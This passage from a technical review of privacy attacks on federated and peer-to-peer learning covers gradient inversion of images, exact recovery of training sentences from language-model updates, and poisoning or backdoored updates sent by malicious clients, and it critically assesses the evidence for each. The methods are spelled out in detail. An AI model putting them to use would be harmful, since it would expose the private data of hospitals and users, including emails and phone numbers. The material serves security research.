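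Other work challenges their conclusion. *The Gradient Puppeteer* (Xiang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports an attack that strengthens the traces of every image in a batch equally and evades detection by clients. However, the paper measures the attack's stealth with D-SNR, which is least informative when no single image stands out. *From Efficiency to Leakage Privacy Backdoor in Federated Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on clients that adapt a large language model by training only a small added module, called an adapter. The malicious server supplies an adapter that stores each training text in a separate neuron, and a later layer of the model cancels the adapter's effect on the output. The attack recovered 59% to 79% of the training texts under secure aggregation without making the model worse, so a client could not detect it from the model's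 performance. But the cancellation requires an output layer whose rows are all identical, which a client could look for in the weights.

On this evidence, a malicious server is easier to detect than a malicious client because its victims hold the altered model, but someone has to check it. A hospital with its own engineers could run these checks, whereas Gboard's users depend on an app written by the company that runs the server.

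### Training without a server

Decentralised or peer-to-peer learning has no server. Each participant exchanges models directly with a few others, called its neighbours. Supporters have claimed that this improves privacy because no central party receives everyone's updates. Pasquini, Raynal and Troncoso (2022) tested this claim in *On the (In)security of Peer-to-Peer Decentralized Machine Learning* and concluded that decentralisation makes an ordinary participant as powerful as a server.

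In this protocol, each user takes a training step on its own data, sends the resulting model to its neighbours, and then replaces its model with the average of its own and those it received. Information spreads slowly as a result. If five users are connected in a row, each of the three in the middle averages three models, and each of the two at the ends averages two. The second user's update reaches the first with a weight of 1/2, but the fifth user's update reaches it with a weight of only 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/2, or 1/54. Until the models converge, each user's model reflects its own data unusually strongly, and the user sends that model to every neighbour.

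Pasquini and colleagues measured the leak with membership inference on image classifiers trained over several network layouts, including a grid in which each user has four neighbours and a real social network of 32 people. A peer-to-peer attacker learned more than a client in federated learning, even at stages when the models were not overfitted and the federated model leaked almost nothing. The difference disappeared only once all users' models had become the same.

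More neighbours reduced this leak, and attacks among 36 users worked less well as the number of neighbours rose from 3 to 24. But a user with more neighbours also sees more individual models, which can reveal a neighbour's gradient. Say the victim's only neighbours are the attacker and one other user, who are also connected to each other. In the last round, the three sent out the values 2, 4 and 6 for some parameter. The attacker saw all three, so it knows that the victim's new starting value is their average, 4. If the victim now sends 3.7 and the learning rate is 0.1, its gradient was (4 − 3.7)/0.1 = 3. A server without secure aggregation would have the same gradient. Pasquini and colleagues used gradients recovered this way to reconstruct pictures from a batch of 16.

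An attacker in peer-to-peer learning can also choose its victim, which a client in federated learning usually can't, because peer-to-peer protocols tend to let users pick their own neighbours. By sending false models, it can steer what its neighbours' models become, much as a malicious server would. The attack is also harder to detect, since no party sees every update and so none can compare the attacker's messages with everyone else's. Pasquini and colleagues found that existing protections could make peer-to-peer learning as private as federated learning only if every user connected to every other, which removes the communication savings that made it attractive.

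*Privacy Attacks in Decentralized Learning* (El Mrini, Cyffers and Bellet, 2024) showed that participants can reconstruct the data of users who are not their neighbours, so distance from the attacker does not guarantee protection. The attacker follows the protocol, knows who is connected to whom, and treats every message as an equation. In the simplest case, the users just average private numbers. For example, three users are connected in a row, with the attacker at one end holding 2, its neighbour holding 5 and the far user holding 11. The neighbour first sends 5, then averages all three numbers and sends 6. The attacker multiplies 6 by three to get the total, 18, and subtracts 2 and 5 to get the far user's 11.

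Training is harder to attack because gradients change from round to round, so each message adds new unknowns. El Mrini and colleagues assume that a user's gradient stays roughly constant apart from random noise, estimate it from many messages, and then reconstruct an image from it. They tested the attack on 31 users in a line, with the attacker at one end. With a very simple model, the attacker obtained informative reconstructions of images from users up to 28 steps away. With a small neural network and handwritten digits, reconstructions were accurate up to 26 steps away.

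The test conditions favoured the attacker. Each user held one image, and the learning rates were very small, which keeps gradients stable. In the tests with the simple model, the attack began when training had nearly converged. Reconstructing the data of a real participant with thousands of records would be much harder. However, secure aggregation among neighbours would not be enough to stop the attack. It hides each neighbour's message inside a sum, which leaves the attacker in the same position as the one at the end of the line, who had only one neighbour.

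## What a client can recover by watching alone

A curious client receives only global models, so it can learn about other people's data only from how those models change between rounds.

### From two models to the residual update

Suppose $c$ clients have equal weights and each takes one step. As the first section showed, a client that holds two successive models can work out the global update, $G = (w_t - w_{t+1})/\eta$, which here is the average of the $c$ gradients. Multiplying by $c$ gives their sum. The client then takes out its own gradient, $G_{\text{own}}$, and averages what is left over the other $c-1$ clients:

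$$R = \frac{cG - G_{\text{own}}}{c-1} .$$

This is the residual update from the second section, rescaled so that it equals the average of the other clients' gradients.

For example, four clients compute gradients of 0.2, 0.5, −0.1 and 0.4 for one parameter, and the last client is the attacker. If the parameter starts the round at 1 and the learning rate is 0.1, its value in the next model is 0.975. The attacker computes the average gradient as (1 − 0.975)/0.1 = 0.25 and the sum as 4 × 0.25 = 1.0. Subtracting its own 0.4 leaves 0.6, so the other three gradients average 0.2. Gradients of 0.9, −0.3 and 0 would have given the same average, so the attacker can't tell who sent what, or even that one of the three values was negative.

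A real model has millions of parameters, and the attacker gets one such average for each. A single average reveals little about the training data, but gradient inversion exploits the fact that the same few examples produced all of them.

### Treating the federation as one large client

Federated averaging weights each client by its number of examples, so every example counts equally in the global update. If four clients hold 16 images each, one image accounts for 1/64 of the update. A server that inverts a single client's update has 16 images to find, and each accounts for 1/16. A client inverting the global update has four times as many unknown images but no more equations. This dilution made many researchers doubt that clients could reconstruct anything.

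Wilson and colleagues (2024, revised June 2025) found that dilution also makes the attacker's job simpler in one respect. The attacker can treat the whole federation as a single "super-client" holding all the images. This is exact when each client takes one step, because the weighted average of the clients' gradients is the gradient over the pooled images. The attacker then needs to know the total number of images, but not the number of clients or how many images each one holds.

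The client doesn't have to subtract its own update. It can leave its own images in the pool and use them to check the reconstruction. If it is unsure of the learning rate or the total image count, it can try several values and keep the ones that best reproduce its own images. The check matters because a wrong learning rate rescales the whole target gradient, and in the experiments of Wilson and colleagues, reconstructions deteriorated quickly as the guess moved away from the true value.

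The pretence breaks down when clients take several steps. After the first step, each client has its own parameters and computes its next gradient there, while the imaginary super-client follows a single path. Wilson and colleagues derive an expected error proportional to

$$\eta^2\, \tau(\tau-1)\, \frac{K-1}{N},$$

where $\tau$ is the number of local steps, $K$ the number of clients and $N$ the total number of images. One step gives no error, and three steps give three times the error of two. Their experiments agree with the formula in direction: extra local steps made the reconstructions worse, mainly when there were many clients. They then let the attacker simulate every client separately, with the labels sorted correctly by client, and the extra steps did no harm at all. So the damage came from the approximation, though a real attacker wouldn't know which labels belong together.

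The formula applies only narrowly, because it ignores higher powers of the learning rate and assumes that all clients draw their data from the same distribution and repeat one batch at every step. The client in the first section, which takes 300 steps over changing batches, is far from meeting these conditions, as are hospitals with different patients.

### Recovering images

Wilson and colleagues tested the attack on ImageNet photographs and handwritten digits. Federations of two, four and eight clients trained on 16 images per client for three local steps, so the attacker had to recover 32, 64 or 128 images at once. The researchers assumed that the attacker knew the total number of images and had already worked out their labels from the gradient by a separate method. The attack took place after the first round, when the parameters were still random. The models were LeNet5, a small network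 from the 1990s, and two residual networks with 9 and 18 layers.

The attacker recovered recognisable pictures at all three sizes. Quality fell gradually as the number of clients grew, with more noise and false colour, and the trend was the same for all three networks. At 16 clients, or 256 images, some pictures still came out well while others were distorted or unrecognisable. Larger batches per client made the attack less effective, as more clients did. Splitting the images unevenly, with 21 at half of the clients and 11 at the rest, made almost no difference, as expected if only the combined pool of images matters.

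Much of the sharpness in the published pictures comes from diffusion models, which are image generators trained on large collections of other pictures, rather than from the victims' gradients. To reduce the number of unknowns, the attacker searches for a 32 by 32 version of each 128 by 128 picture, so each recovered pixel stands for a block of 16 original pixels. Wilson and colleagues use the diffusion models to add finer detail.

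Wilson and colleagues use these generators in two ways. One cleans up and enlarges the raw result while staying close to its pixels, and it improved the quality score by 20% to 30% with two to eight clients. The other searches for an image the generator could produce that resembles the raw result. It starts from a random picture of the right class and moves towards the victim's picture over many rounds, until a person looking at the output decides to stop. The outline and main colours reflect the victim's photograph, but the fine texture comes from the generator. They advise against comparing the second kind of output numerically with the raw reconstructions.

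Their quality score, LPIPS, needs careful interpretation for the same reason. It measures how different two images look to a neural network, and Wilson and colleagues note that it penalizes blur much more than invented detail. A plausible but invented image can therefore score better than a blurry but accurate one. This matters little for a photograph of a dog, where the raw picture already shows the subject. In a medical scan, the fine detail may be the sensitive part, and a generator's guess at it would reveal nothing about the patient.

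In his master's thesis, Wilson compares this gradient inversion attack with FedInverse, an earlier attack by a curious client. FedInverse searches for inputs that the global model has overfitted, without using updates. It works best on complex models after long training and is less affected by the number of clients, but its images look much less like the originals. The comparison is only suggestive because it uses five published examples for each FedInverse method. If it holds, a client could use gradient inversion in the first rounds, while gradients are large, and FedInverse much later.

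The intended setting is a handful of hospitals that pool scans of a rare disease because none has enough of its own. This setting has the few clients and few images that the attack needs. The attack also needs a random starting model, which is less certain because many federations start with a pretrained model, as the drug companies did with OpenFold3.

### What the server's failures imply for a client

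Without secure aggregation, a server sees every client's update separately, while a client sees only the average of the updates. The server therefore has all the information in the average. If a server can't reconstruct an image from one client's update, a client that watches the same round has no better chance, so evidence of what servers can recover gives an upper bound for curious clients.

In *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (August 2025, since revised), Valadi, Beerens and colleagues found that even a server can recover little from modern image models. They gave the server nearly every advantage: a single image, a single step, a known label, and target images chosen because they were easy to attack. Of five modern classifiers trained on ImageNet at the usual resolution, only Swin-T yielded an image with recognisable structure. Two others leaked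 faint traces of colour, and the last two yielded almost pure noise. When the batch grew from one image to two, reconstruction from Swin-T failed too. A client watching two other participants, each with a single image, would already be past the point where reconstruction failed.

Small design choices had large effects. Valadi and colleagues attacked two 18-layer networks of identical size that differed only in whether a normalisation layer came before or after each convolution. The attack worked only on the network with normalisation before the convolution. They also ran the first tests on object detectors, which find and label several objects in an image. All three detectors resisted the attack when clients trained them in the normal way.

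An attack can fail because the search is poor, so they also tested whether the gradient lacked the information needed to recover the image. They moved in a straight line from random noise to the true image and compared each step with ten random steps of the same length. If the gradient identifies the image, the step towards it should reduce the gradient mismatch most. For one detector, YOLOv8-nano, the best random step reduced it more 97% of the time, so a search starting from noise has nothing to guide it to the image. The test has limits. For two classifiers, the mismatch did favour steps towards the true image but the attack still failed, and at ImageNet resolution the test could not separate vulnerable models from resistant ones.

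Another of their experiments is directly relevant to the diffusion models. They started the search from the true image with a known amount of noise added, which gives the attacker a better prior than any generator could. Two of the five attacked models let the attacker recover the image from any starting point. For the other three, the result was only about as good as the starting point, so on models like these a strong prior mostly returns what the attacker put in.

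Two more assumptions behind these attacks are harder for a client to meet than for a server. *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* showed in 2021 that a leading attack relied on knowing the private labels and the exact batch statistics, which are the averages that normalisation layers compute from the victim's batch. Without the statistics, the attacker could not recover a recognisable high-resolution image. A server can sometimes work them out because clients may send it their running averages, but a client would at best receive an average across all participants. Labels are hard to infer when several images share one, because the gradient doesn't show how many images have that label. Shared labels are more common for a client, since the update it sees is computed from everyone's images.

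In another review titled *SoK*, Du, Hu and colleagues similarly conclude that practical local training severely limits gradient leakage attacks and that the threat to working systems is small.

Valadi and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one target image per setting and left out attacks that use learned priors, some of which have reconstructed full-size images from a vision transformer's gradients. They also warn that common medical imaging setups, with small networks and low resolution, resemble the configurations they found vulnerable. Wilson and colleagues attacked small, untrained networks too, so the results are compatible. A consortium of hospitals with a simple model is more exposed than a company that fine-tunes a modern one. The whole argument concerns images, and Valadi and colleagues leave open whether it transfers to other kinds of data. Text behaves quite differently.

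### The hidden-dimension barrier for text

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, from a fixed vocabulary of tens of thousands. This helps an attacker trying to recover text, who can test every token instead of searching a continuous space of pixel values, as they would for an image.

Petrov, Dimitrov and colleagues (2024), in *DAGER*, built a server-side attack on this idea. A language model represents each token as a list of $d$ numbers, its embedding, and $d$ is the model's hidden dimension. The first attention layer multiplies the embeddings by a table of weights $W$. By the chain rule used in the first section for a linear layer, the gradient of that table is

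$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W} = X^\top \frac{\partial L}{\partial Q},$$

where the rows of $X$ are the embeddings of the tokens in the text and $Q$ is the layer's output. Every column of this gradient is therefore a mixture of the embeddings of tokens the client used.

If embeddings have only three numbers each, the embeddings of a two-token text span a plane, and the columns of the gradient all lie in that plane. The embedding of any other token almost certainly lies outside it, so the attacker checks each token in the vocabulary against the plane and keeps those that fit. The embeddings of a three-token text span all of three-dimensional space, so every token passes and the attacker can't tell which ones were in the text.

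The same thing happens in a real model once the number of tokens reaches $d$. With fewer tokens, the attack finds the tokens and then rebuilds each sentence from left to right with a similar test on the second layer. Text-generating models process each position using only the tokens up to that point, so the attacker can test a partial sentence without knowing how it ends.

Tests on short film reviews showed the barrier. With GPT-2, which has a hidden dimension of 768, the word overlap between recovered and true text was 98% for a batch of 32 reviews, 2.8% for 64 and zero for 128. With a version of Llama 2 that has a hidden dimension of 4,096, the overlap was still 99.7% for a batch of 128. Larger models therefore leak more text per update.

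*SOMP* (Li and Li, 2026) lowered the barrier for servers. The attack generates many plausible sentences, computes the gradient each would produce, and picks the small set whose gradients sum most closely to the observed one. It recovered meaningful text from batches of up to 128, though with errors, and Li and Li do not claim that recovery is guaranteed.

A client reaches the barrier much sooner than a server does. Suppose four other clients each train GPT-2 on 32 sentences of 16 tokens. Each client's update covers 512 tokens, which is below 768, so a server that sees the updates separately can apply the test to each one. The client sees only the residual, which covers all 2,048 tokens and is therefore above 768. Until late 2026, this was a good reason to think that exact text was safe from other clients even when it was not safe from the server.

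### Recovering sentences by subtraction

*Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients During Federated Learning* (Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues, 2026) overcomes the barrier with an attack that needs one round's residual update and the public model. The attacker repeats the attack's four stages until they yield no new sentences.

The first stage lists the tokens in the other clients' text. Only the rows of the embedding table for tokens that occur in the text receive a gradient, so the attacker looks for rows that are not zero. The hidden dimension doesn't limit this step. In the main test, the list contained 866 of the 921 distinct tokens and no false ones.

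That works in models with separate tables for reading and predicting tokens. Many models, especially small ones meant for phones, use one table for both, and predicting gives almost every row some gradient. Shrikanth and colleagues can still make a list for these models, but it has many more false entries. For GPT-2, the list included 875 of the 906 tokens that were present, though only about a fifth of the tokens on it were correct.

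The second stage turns the list into candidate sentences. Suppose a client's text contains "the cat sat on the mat". When training reaches "mat", it pushes the row for "mat" in the prediction table towards the model's internal state after reading "the cat sat on the". Every client has the same global model, so the attacker can feed it those five words, compute the same state, and check whether the row for "mat" in the residual points towards it. The attack builds sentences word by word, preferring tokens that pass this comparison and to which the model assigns high probability. Without the comparison, the attack recovered no sentences, and without the model's probabilities it recovered 48 instead of 100.

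Most candidates are wrong, so the third stage checks them. For each candidate, the attacker computes the gradient the sentence would have produced. If the sentence really was in the data, that gradient should be present in the residual, shrunk by the same factor for every word. For each word the attacker estimates the factor as

$$\beta = \frac{\langle g, r \rangle}{\lVert g \rVert^2},$$

where $g$ is the gradient the candidate would produce for that word and $r$ is what the residual holds for it. The attacker accepts the sentence only if enough words fit well, their factors agree, and one of the fitting words is near the end. The last condition stops it from accepting the first half of a sentence as the whole.

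A second measurement has to fit the same factor, which limits the full attack to certain kinds of model. Each block of a language model has an attention part, which mixes information between words, and a feed-forward part, which handles each position separately. In a parallel-residual design, both parts receive the same input, so the feed-forward part of the first block processes each word before any mixing. The attacker can compute its activity for every word on the list and then solve for the error signal that belongs to each word. This doesn't work in a sequential design, because attention mixes the words before they reach the feed-forward part.

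The fourth stage, which Shrikanth and colleagues call peeling, removes what the attacker has found:

$$R_{\text{new}} = R - \sum_{x} \beta_x \nabla L(x).$$

The sum runs over the recovered sentences $x$, and $\nabla L(x)$ is the gradient each produces. Suppose two sentences both contain "insulin", each present with a factor of 0.01, and for simplicity each word's gradient is a single number. The first sentence produces 5 for "insulin" and the second produces 3, so the residual holds 0.05 + 0.03 = 0.08. Dividing this by each sentence's gradient gives a factor of 0.016 for the first and 0.027 for the second. Neither is the correct 0.01, so the word can't serve as evidence for either sentence. If the first sentence passes because enough of its other words agree, the attacker subtracts its 0.05. The remaining 0.03 gives the second sentence a factor of 0.01, which agrees with the rest of its words.

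Peeling nearly doubled the number of sentences recovered in the main test, which used Pythia-160M, a model with a hidden dimension of 768. The test had four clients and 2,048 tokens, and the residual was 2.7 times the barrier. The clients other than the attacker held 128 short film-review sentences between them. The first pass recovered 51 of these exactly, and seven further passes added 49, for a total of 100. The attacker accepted no false sentences.

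For aggregates of up to four times the hidden dimension, Shrikanth and colleagues report exact recovery of up to 80.2% of sentences. Some individual tests exceeded that rate, including one at 2.7 times the hidden dimension, in which the attack recovered 123 of 128 email extracts and 117 of 128 sentences of medical text. The recovered emails included exact copies of phone numbers, a home address and a mention of a doctor's appointment.

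The test in *DAGER* fails when the total number of tokens reaches the hidden dimension. The new attack avoids this limit because its solving step needs the number of distinct tokens to stay below the width of the feed-forward layer, which is larger than the hidden dimension. Text repeats itself, so the 2,048 tokens in the main test included only 921 distinct ones. Repetition also has a drawback, since each use of a token adds its own signal to the same row.

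### How strong the text result is

Shrikanth and colleagues refer to "malicious adversaries" in their abstract and say that exact recovery by a malicious client had previously been infeasible. Their threat model, however, describes an honest-but-curious client. Because this client sends a true update, it is curious but not malicious, and the server has no false upload to detect.

The comparison exaggerates the gap with earlier attacks. *DAGER*, *SOMP* and an older method called FILM recovered no sentence exactly in any test, even below the barrier. For *DAGER*, this is partly because of the scoring. When a model trains to predict the next token, the last token of a sentence is only a target, so *DAGER* cannot recover it from the part of the gradient it reads. A recovery that misses only that token counts as zero, although *DAGER* reports more than 99% word overlap in this setting.

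Shrikanth and colleagues also limited how long *DAGER* could search and counted runs that hit the limit as failures. They had to rebuild *SOMP* from its description, and they ran FILM without the memorised private text it relies on. Their attack also scored highest on partial overlap in almost all settings, so its advantage is real, but the zero scores are better evidence above the barrier than below it.

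Recovery falls as the aggregate grows. With 512 sentences of eight tokens, about five times the barrier, the attack recovered a little over 40% of the sentences. Recovery was similar whether the sentences came from many clients with small batches or a few with large ones, which supports treating the other clients as one large client. With 512 sentences of 16 tokens, more than ten times the barrier, the attack recovered between 42 and 76 sentences, depending on the kind of text. Eventually no sentence passes the check, so the attack has nothing to subtract and stops.

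Length is a more awkward limit, because the claim of perfect precision doesn't hold for longer text. The attack recovered every email extract of up to 48 tokens from a pool of 32. At 96 tokens, recovery dropped sharply and a third of the accepted sentences were wrong. Most of the other tests used sentences cut to eight or 16 tokens, a dozen words or fewer. A client that tried to steal long medical notes would recover few of them and couldn't be sure which were real.

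The model's architecture matters as much. The full attack works on parallel-residual models such as Pythia and GPT-J. Shrikanth and colleagues used a reduced version for GPT-2, and only 38 of the 57 sentences it accepted across all tests were correct. On Mistral-7B, a larger sequential model, the reduced version recovered 7 of 32 sentences.

The attack also assumes full fine-tuning, in which every client updates every weight, including the embedding table. Many federations train only small added adapters, and if the embedding table stays fixed, the first stage has no embedding updates to use. A server depends less on full fine-tuning. *DAGER* recovered about 94% to 95% of the text from adapter updates when given one client's update separately from the others.

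Recovery stayed the same across 20 combinations of local steps and learning rates, so these ordinary variations in training gave little protection. In the image attack, by contrast, extra local steps made recovery worse. The attack was also quick, taking 11 to 19 minutes on one graphics processor with 1,024 tokens in the aggregate.

The attack recovered nothing when the server used FedAdam, which rescales the update for each parameter separately and so destroys the relative sizes that the third stage compares. Shrikanth and colleagues caution that an attack designed to account for FedAdam might still work. Adding noise to the gradients also reduced exact recovery to zero.

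A client that recovers a sentence from the clients' combined training data has to guess whose it is, while a server that sees individual updates knows which client sent each one. The guess is easy when the text is an email that ends with a name and phone number.

How much of this carries over to real federations depends on the size of a round. If 1,000 phones each train on ten messages of 16 tokens, the residual covers 160,000 tokens, about 200 times the hidden dimension of a model like Pythia-160M, and the attack fails. It also fails against a hospital that trains on thousands of notes in one round. The attack is a risk when a few institutions exchange updates after every small batch, particularly with a large model. A round of 2,048 tokens is well over the limit for Pythia-160M but only half of GPT-J's hidden dimension of 4,096.

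## How false updates can make reconstruction easier

A client that only watches has to work with whatever gradients the honest clients produce, but a maliciously curious client can send false updates that change the model, to try to make the honest clients' next gradients more revealing. Researchers have tried two almost opposite approaches. Yue and colleagues keep the whole model badly trained, while Wei and colleagues wait until training has nearly finished and then make the model fail on a single class.

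### Why a badly trained model gives more away

When a classifier trains on an image, its output error for each class is the probability it gave that class minus the target, which is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. A new digit classifier might give each of the ten digits a probability of 0.1. For an image of a 3, the error for that digit is then 0.1 − 1 = −0.9. A trained model might give the 3 a probability of 0.99, which shrinks the error to −0.01. Backpropagation computes the gradient from this error, layer by layer, so the trained model's gradient from the same image is about 90 times smaller, all else being equal.

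Most images contribute little to the combined update of a trained model, which is dominated by the few images the model still gets wrong. Every image contributes strongly if the model is untrained.

A client that slows training could keep the federation in this early, revealing phase longer. The simplest way is sign flipping, in which the attacker computes an honest gradient, reverses its sign and multiplies it by some factor $\kappa$. Suppose there are ten clients, and each would send 1 for some parameter if it were honest. If one of them sends $-\kappa$ instead, the average falls from 1 to $(9 - \kappa)/10$. The average is 0.8 for $\kappa = 1$, which only slows learning, and 0 for $\kappa = 9$, which stops it.

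### A theorem about training progress

Yue and colleagues support this idea with a theorem. Let $G_t$ be the global update in round $t$, and let $\psi$ be the attacker's reconstruction procedure, which turns a global update into an estimate of a private image $x$. The proof rests on the inequality

$$\lVert x - \psi(G_t) \rVert \le \lVert x - \psi(G_0) \rVert + L_\psi \lVert G_0 - G_t \rVert .$$

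The error in round $t$ is at most the error in the first round plus an allowance for how far the global update has moved since. The constant $L_\psi$ is the most that the reconstruction can change per unit of change in the update. The rest of the proof limits the movement by how much training has reduced the loss. For clients that take one step per round and may add noise for differential privacy, the result is

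$$\text{RMSE}_t \le \min\left\{ O\big(\rho_0\, \Delta_{t+1} + \rho_1\, \sigma + e_0\big),\; \frac{2v}{\sqrt{d_{\text{in}}}} \right\}.$$

RMSE, the root mean square error, measures the typical per-pixel difference between the real images and the reconstructions, and $O$ omits a constant factor. The other terms are as follows.

- $\Delta_{t+1} = \sqrt{f(w_0) - f(w_{t+1})}$ measures training progress, where $f$ is the average loss over all clients. If the loss has fallen from 2.3 to 0.3, $\Delta$ is about 1.4. If an attacker has held the loss at 1.3, $\Delta$ is 1.
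- $\rho_0 = 2L_\psi\sqrt{2L_g t}$ grows with the number of rounds. $L_g$ limits how fast gradients can change as the parameters move.
- $\rho_1 \sigma$ is the effect of noise of strength $\sigma$, with $\rho_1 = 2\sqrt{2d}\, L_\psi C t / (\sqrt{M} B)$ for $d$ parameters, $M$ clients, batches of $B$ examples and a maximum gradient length of $C$. Without noise the term disappears.
- $e_0$ is the largest error on any image in the first round. It depends on the model's starting weights, the data and the inversion method.
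- $2v/\sqrt{d_{\text{in}}}$ is a ceiling that holds whatever the attacker does, where $v$ is the length of an image written as a list of $d_{\text{in}}$ pixel values. If black is 0, an attacker who always guessed an all-black picture would have an error of $v/\sqrt{d_{\text{in}}}$, so the ceiling is twice the error of that guess.

Less training progress means a smaller $\Delta$ and a smaller bound, so Yue and colleagues conjecture that poisoning helps the attacker. They also expect reconstruction error to rise with the number of clients, because more clients usually improve training and add more varied images, some of which will be hard to recover.

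The theorem only gives an upper bound on the error, so it does not prove that poisoning helps. If the bound falls from 0.6 to 0.5, the actual error could still rise from 0.3 to 0.4.

The proof also leaves out the attacker. It treats each new global model as the old one minus the average of $M$ honest gradients, then uses a standard result that such steps reduce the loss. A client that sends a flipped gradient breaks both assumptions. If the poisoning pushes the loss above its starting value, $\Delta$ becomes the square root of a negative number. A large false update can also move $G_t$ further from $G_0$, and the proof requires that distance to be small.

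Other assumptions fit real attacks poorly. The proof compares reconstructions of the same image in the first round and in round $t$, although clients usually draw new images each time. It assumes that small changes in the update cause only small changes in the reconstruction, which a search starting from random noise does not guarantee. It also covers only one local step, a simplification that *SoK*, the review of gradient leakage by Du, Hu and colleagues, finds often in this literature. Yue and colleagues ran their experiments with five steps and left the theory of that case to future work. The evidence for their attack therefore comes from the experiments.

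### The attack and its tests

The attack combines reconstruction with poisoning. To reconstruct images, the attacker runs gradient inversion on the global update, but adjusts the codes of an autoencoder instead of adjusting pixels directly. An autoencoder is a network trained to compress images into short codes and rebuild them. Every candidate is therefore an image the autoencoder can produce, so the search excludes pure noise.

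The attacker must also guess how the server combines updates. Under plain averaging, the global update mixes everyone's gradients, but under Krum it is a single client's update. The attack therefore generates a dummy gradient $\tilde g_m$ for each client $m$, combines them with several stand-in rules $\Phi_q$, and keeps the rule and the codes $z$ that fit best:

$$\min_{q,\, z}\; \big\lVert \Phi_q(\tilde g_1, \dots, \tilde g_M) - G \big\rVert^2 .$$

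One stand-in is the plain average. A median depends on only one or two clients' values and gives the search no information about the rest, so the attack replaces it with a weighted average that gives more weight to values near the middle. For the values 1, 2 and 9, which have a mean of 4 and a median of 2, this weighted average is about 2.0. For Krum, the attack picks one dummy gradient at random.

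For the poisoning half of the attack, Yue and colleagues tried three kinds of false update, none of which requires other clients' data. These were sign flipping, a list of random numbers, and a backdoor, in which the attacker adds a pixel pattern to its own images, labels them falsely and trains on them. As a control, an attacker ran the same reconstruction but uploaded honest updates.

The researchers simulated ten clients training LeNet-5, a small network with two convolutional and three fully connected layers. They used MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing), which both contain 28 by 28 greyscale images. They split the data so unevenly that most of each client's images came from a few classes. Each client took five training steps per round with batches of 100 images, and the researchers averaged the results over five runs.

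As predicted, the control's reconstruction error generally rose as training went on, and all three poisoning methods kept the error lower than the control's. Sign flipping usually kept it lowest.

On MNIST, the model's accuracy fell from 81.4% to 68.5% with random updates, 57.3% with the backdoor and 48.1% with sign flipping. On Fashion-MNIST, sign flipping cut it from 72.5% to 46.7%. Backdoors normally leave ordinary accuracy almost unchanged, so a 24-point loss on MNIST is a poor result for the method meant to be stealthier. The model was weak even without an attack, since small networks trained on pooled data routinely exceed 98% on MNIST. The experiments therefore provide little evidence of how poisoning would affect a well-trained model.

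### How good the reconstructions were

Yue and colleagues measured the error after ten rounds for three common ways of choosing the network's random starting weights, and these figures show the size of the effect most clearly. Kaiming was the default in their other experiments. The last row of the table gives the error of a uniform grey image at the dataset's average brightness, assuming that pixel values run from 0 to 1. Anyone could produce that image without seeing a gradient.

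| RMSE after ten rounds | MNIST, honest uploads | MNIST, backdoor | Fashion-MNIST, honest uploads | Fashion-MNIST, backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaiming | 0.291 | 0.278 | 0.392 | 0.388 |
| LeCun | 0.285 | 0.265 | 0.352 | 0.335 |
| Orthogonal | 0.277 | 0.247 | 0.336 | 0.323 |
| Uniform grey image | 0.308 | 0.308 | 0.353 | 0.353 |

With the default weights, the backdoor reduced the error by about 4% on MNIST and 1% on Fashion-MNIST. On Fashion-MNIST, the choice of starting weights mattered more than the backdoor, but a client doesn't choose those weights. Switching from Kaiming to orthogonal weights lowered the error by 0.056 for an attacker who uploaded honest updates, while the backdoor lowered it by 0.004 with Kaiming weights. Yue and colleagues don't report the spread between runs, so the 0.004 reduction could be chance.

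On the 0-to-1 scale, the default reconstructions are close to worthless. On MNIST, their error is about 5% lower than that of a uniform grey image, or 10% lower with the backdoor. On Fashion-MNIST, their error is higher than the grey image's with or without the backdoor. Only the orthogonal weights give a clear margin on both datasets. With the backdoor, their error is about 20% lower than the grey image's on MNIST and 8% lower on Fashion-MNIST. The average of all the training images would be a better blind guess than uniform grey.

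This judgement depends on the pixel scale, which Yue and colleagues do not state. If their pixels ran from −1 to 1, the grey image would score 0.62 on MNIST and 0.71 on Fashion-MNIST, much worse than the attack. One of their comparisons makes that scale less likely. In the first round, they also ran the gradient inversion attack of Geiping and colleagues, which works on pixels directly. Its images were less recognisable than theirs and scored 0.41 on MNIST and 0.43 on Fashion-MNIST, compared with 0.29 and 0.33 for their own method. On a scale from −1 to 1, even these images would score far better than plain grey, which seems inconsistent with how they look.

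The gradients also probably contributed little, because the global update contains far fewer numbers than there are pixels to recover. Nine honest clients with 100 images each, at 784 pixels per image, have 705,600 pixel values between them. The update contains one number for each LeNet-5 parameter, or about 44,000 or 62,000 in total, depending on whether the first layer pads the image. That is one number for every 11 to 16 unknown pixels, compared with about 250 numbers per pixel in the first section's example of a single image and a larger network. If clients draw a fresh batch for each of their five steps, the number of unknown pixels rises to 3.5 million.

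Codes reduce the number of unknowns because the attacker solves for one code per image instead of 784 pixels. With 900 images, each code could contain at most about 50 to 70 numbers before the unknowns outnumbered the gradient's entries. Codes of that length can represent digits, but most of the detail then comes from what the autoencoder learned before the attack. Yue and colleagues do not state which images they trained it on. If they used MNIST, the autoencoder could produce plausible digits without any information from the victims.

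Running the same attack on a global update computed from unrelated images would show how much the victims' data contribute to the reconstructions. If the error stayed about the same, the pictures would be coming from the autoencoder. Without that test, the experiments are modest evidence that poisoning slows training and slightly lowers the reconstruction error, and weak evidence that a client in such a federation can recover anyone's actual images.

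### Making one class stand out

Slowing all of training makes every image's gradient larger at once, and the attacker still has to separate hundreds of them. The 2023 attack of Wei and colleagues avoids this difficulty by making only one image's gradient large. If $G_{\text{tar}}$ is the part of the combined gradient that comes from an image of the targeted class and $G_{\text{rest}}$ the part that comes from all the others, then

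$$G = G_{\text{tar}} + G_{\text{rest}} \approx G_{\text{tar}} \quad \text{when } G_{\text{tar}} \text{ is much larger.}$$

The attacker can then treat the global update as the gradient of a single image. This requires a nearly converged model, because the other images must produce almost no gradient. In one test with 100 classes of images, the average loss after poisoning was 30.5 on the targeted class and 0.001 on the rest. A loss of 0.001 means the model gives the right class a probability of about 0.999. For a typical image outside the targeted class, the output error used to compute the gradient is therefore about 0.001, compared with nearly 1 for a targeted image.

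The attacker first trains a private copy of the model that does well on every class except the targeted one. It then sends updates that pull the global model towards this copy, mixed with honest-looking updates so that a server that filters outliers is less likely to reject them. Finally, it runs gradient inversion on each new global update until it recovers an image of the targeted class.

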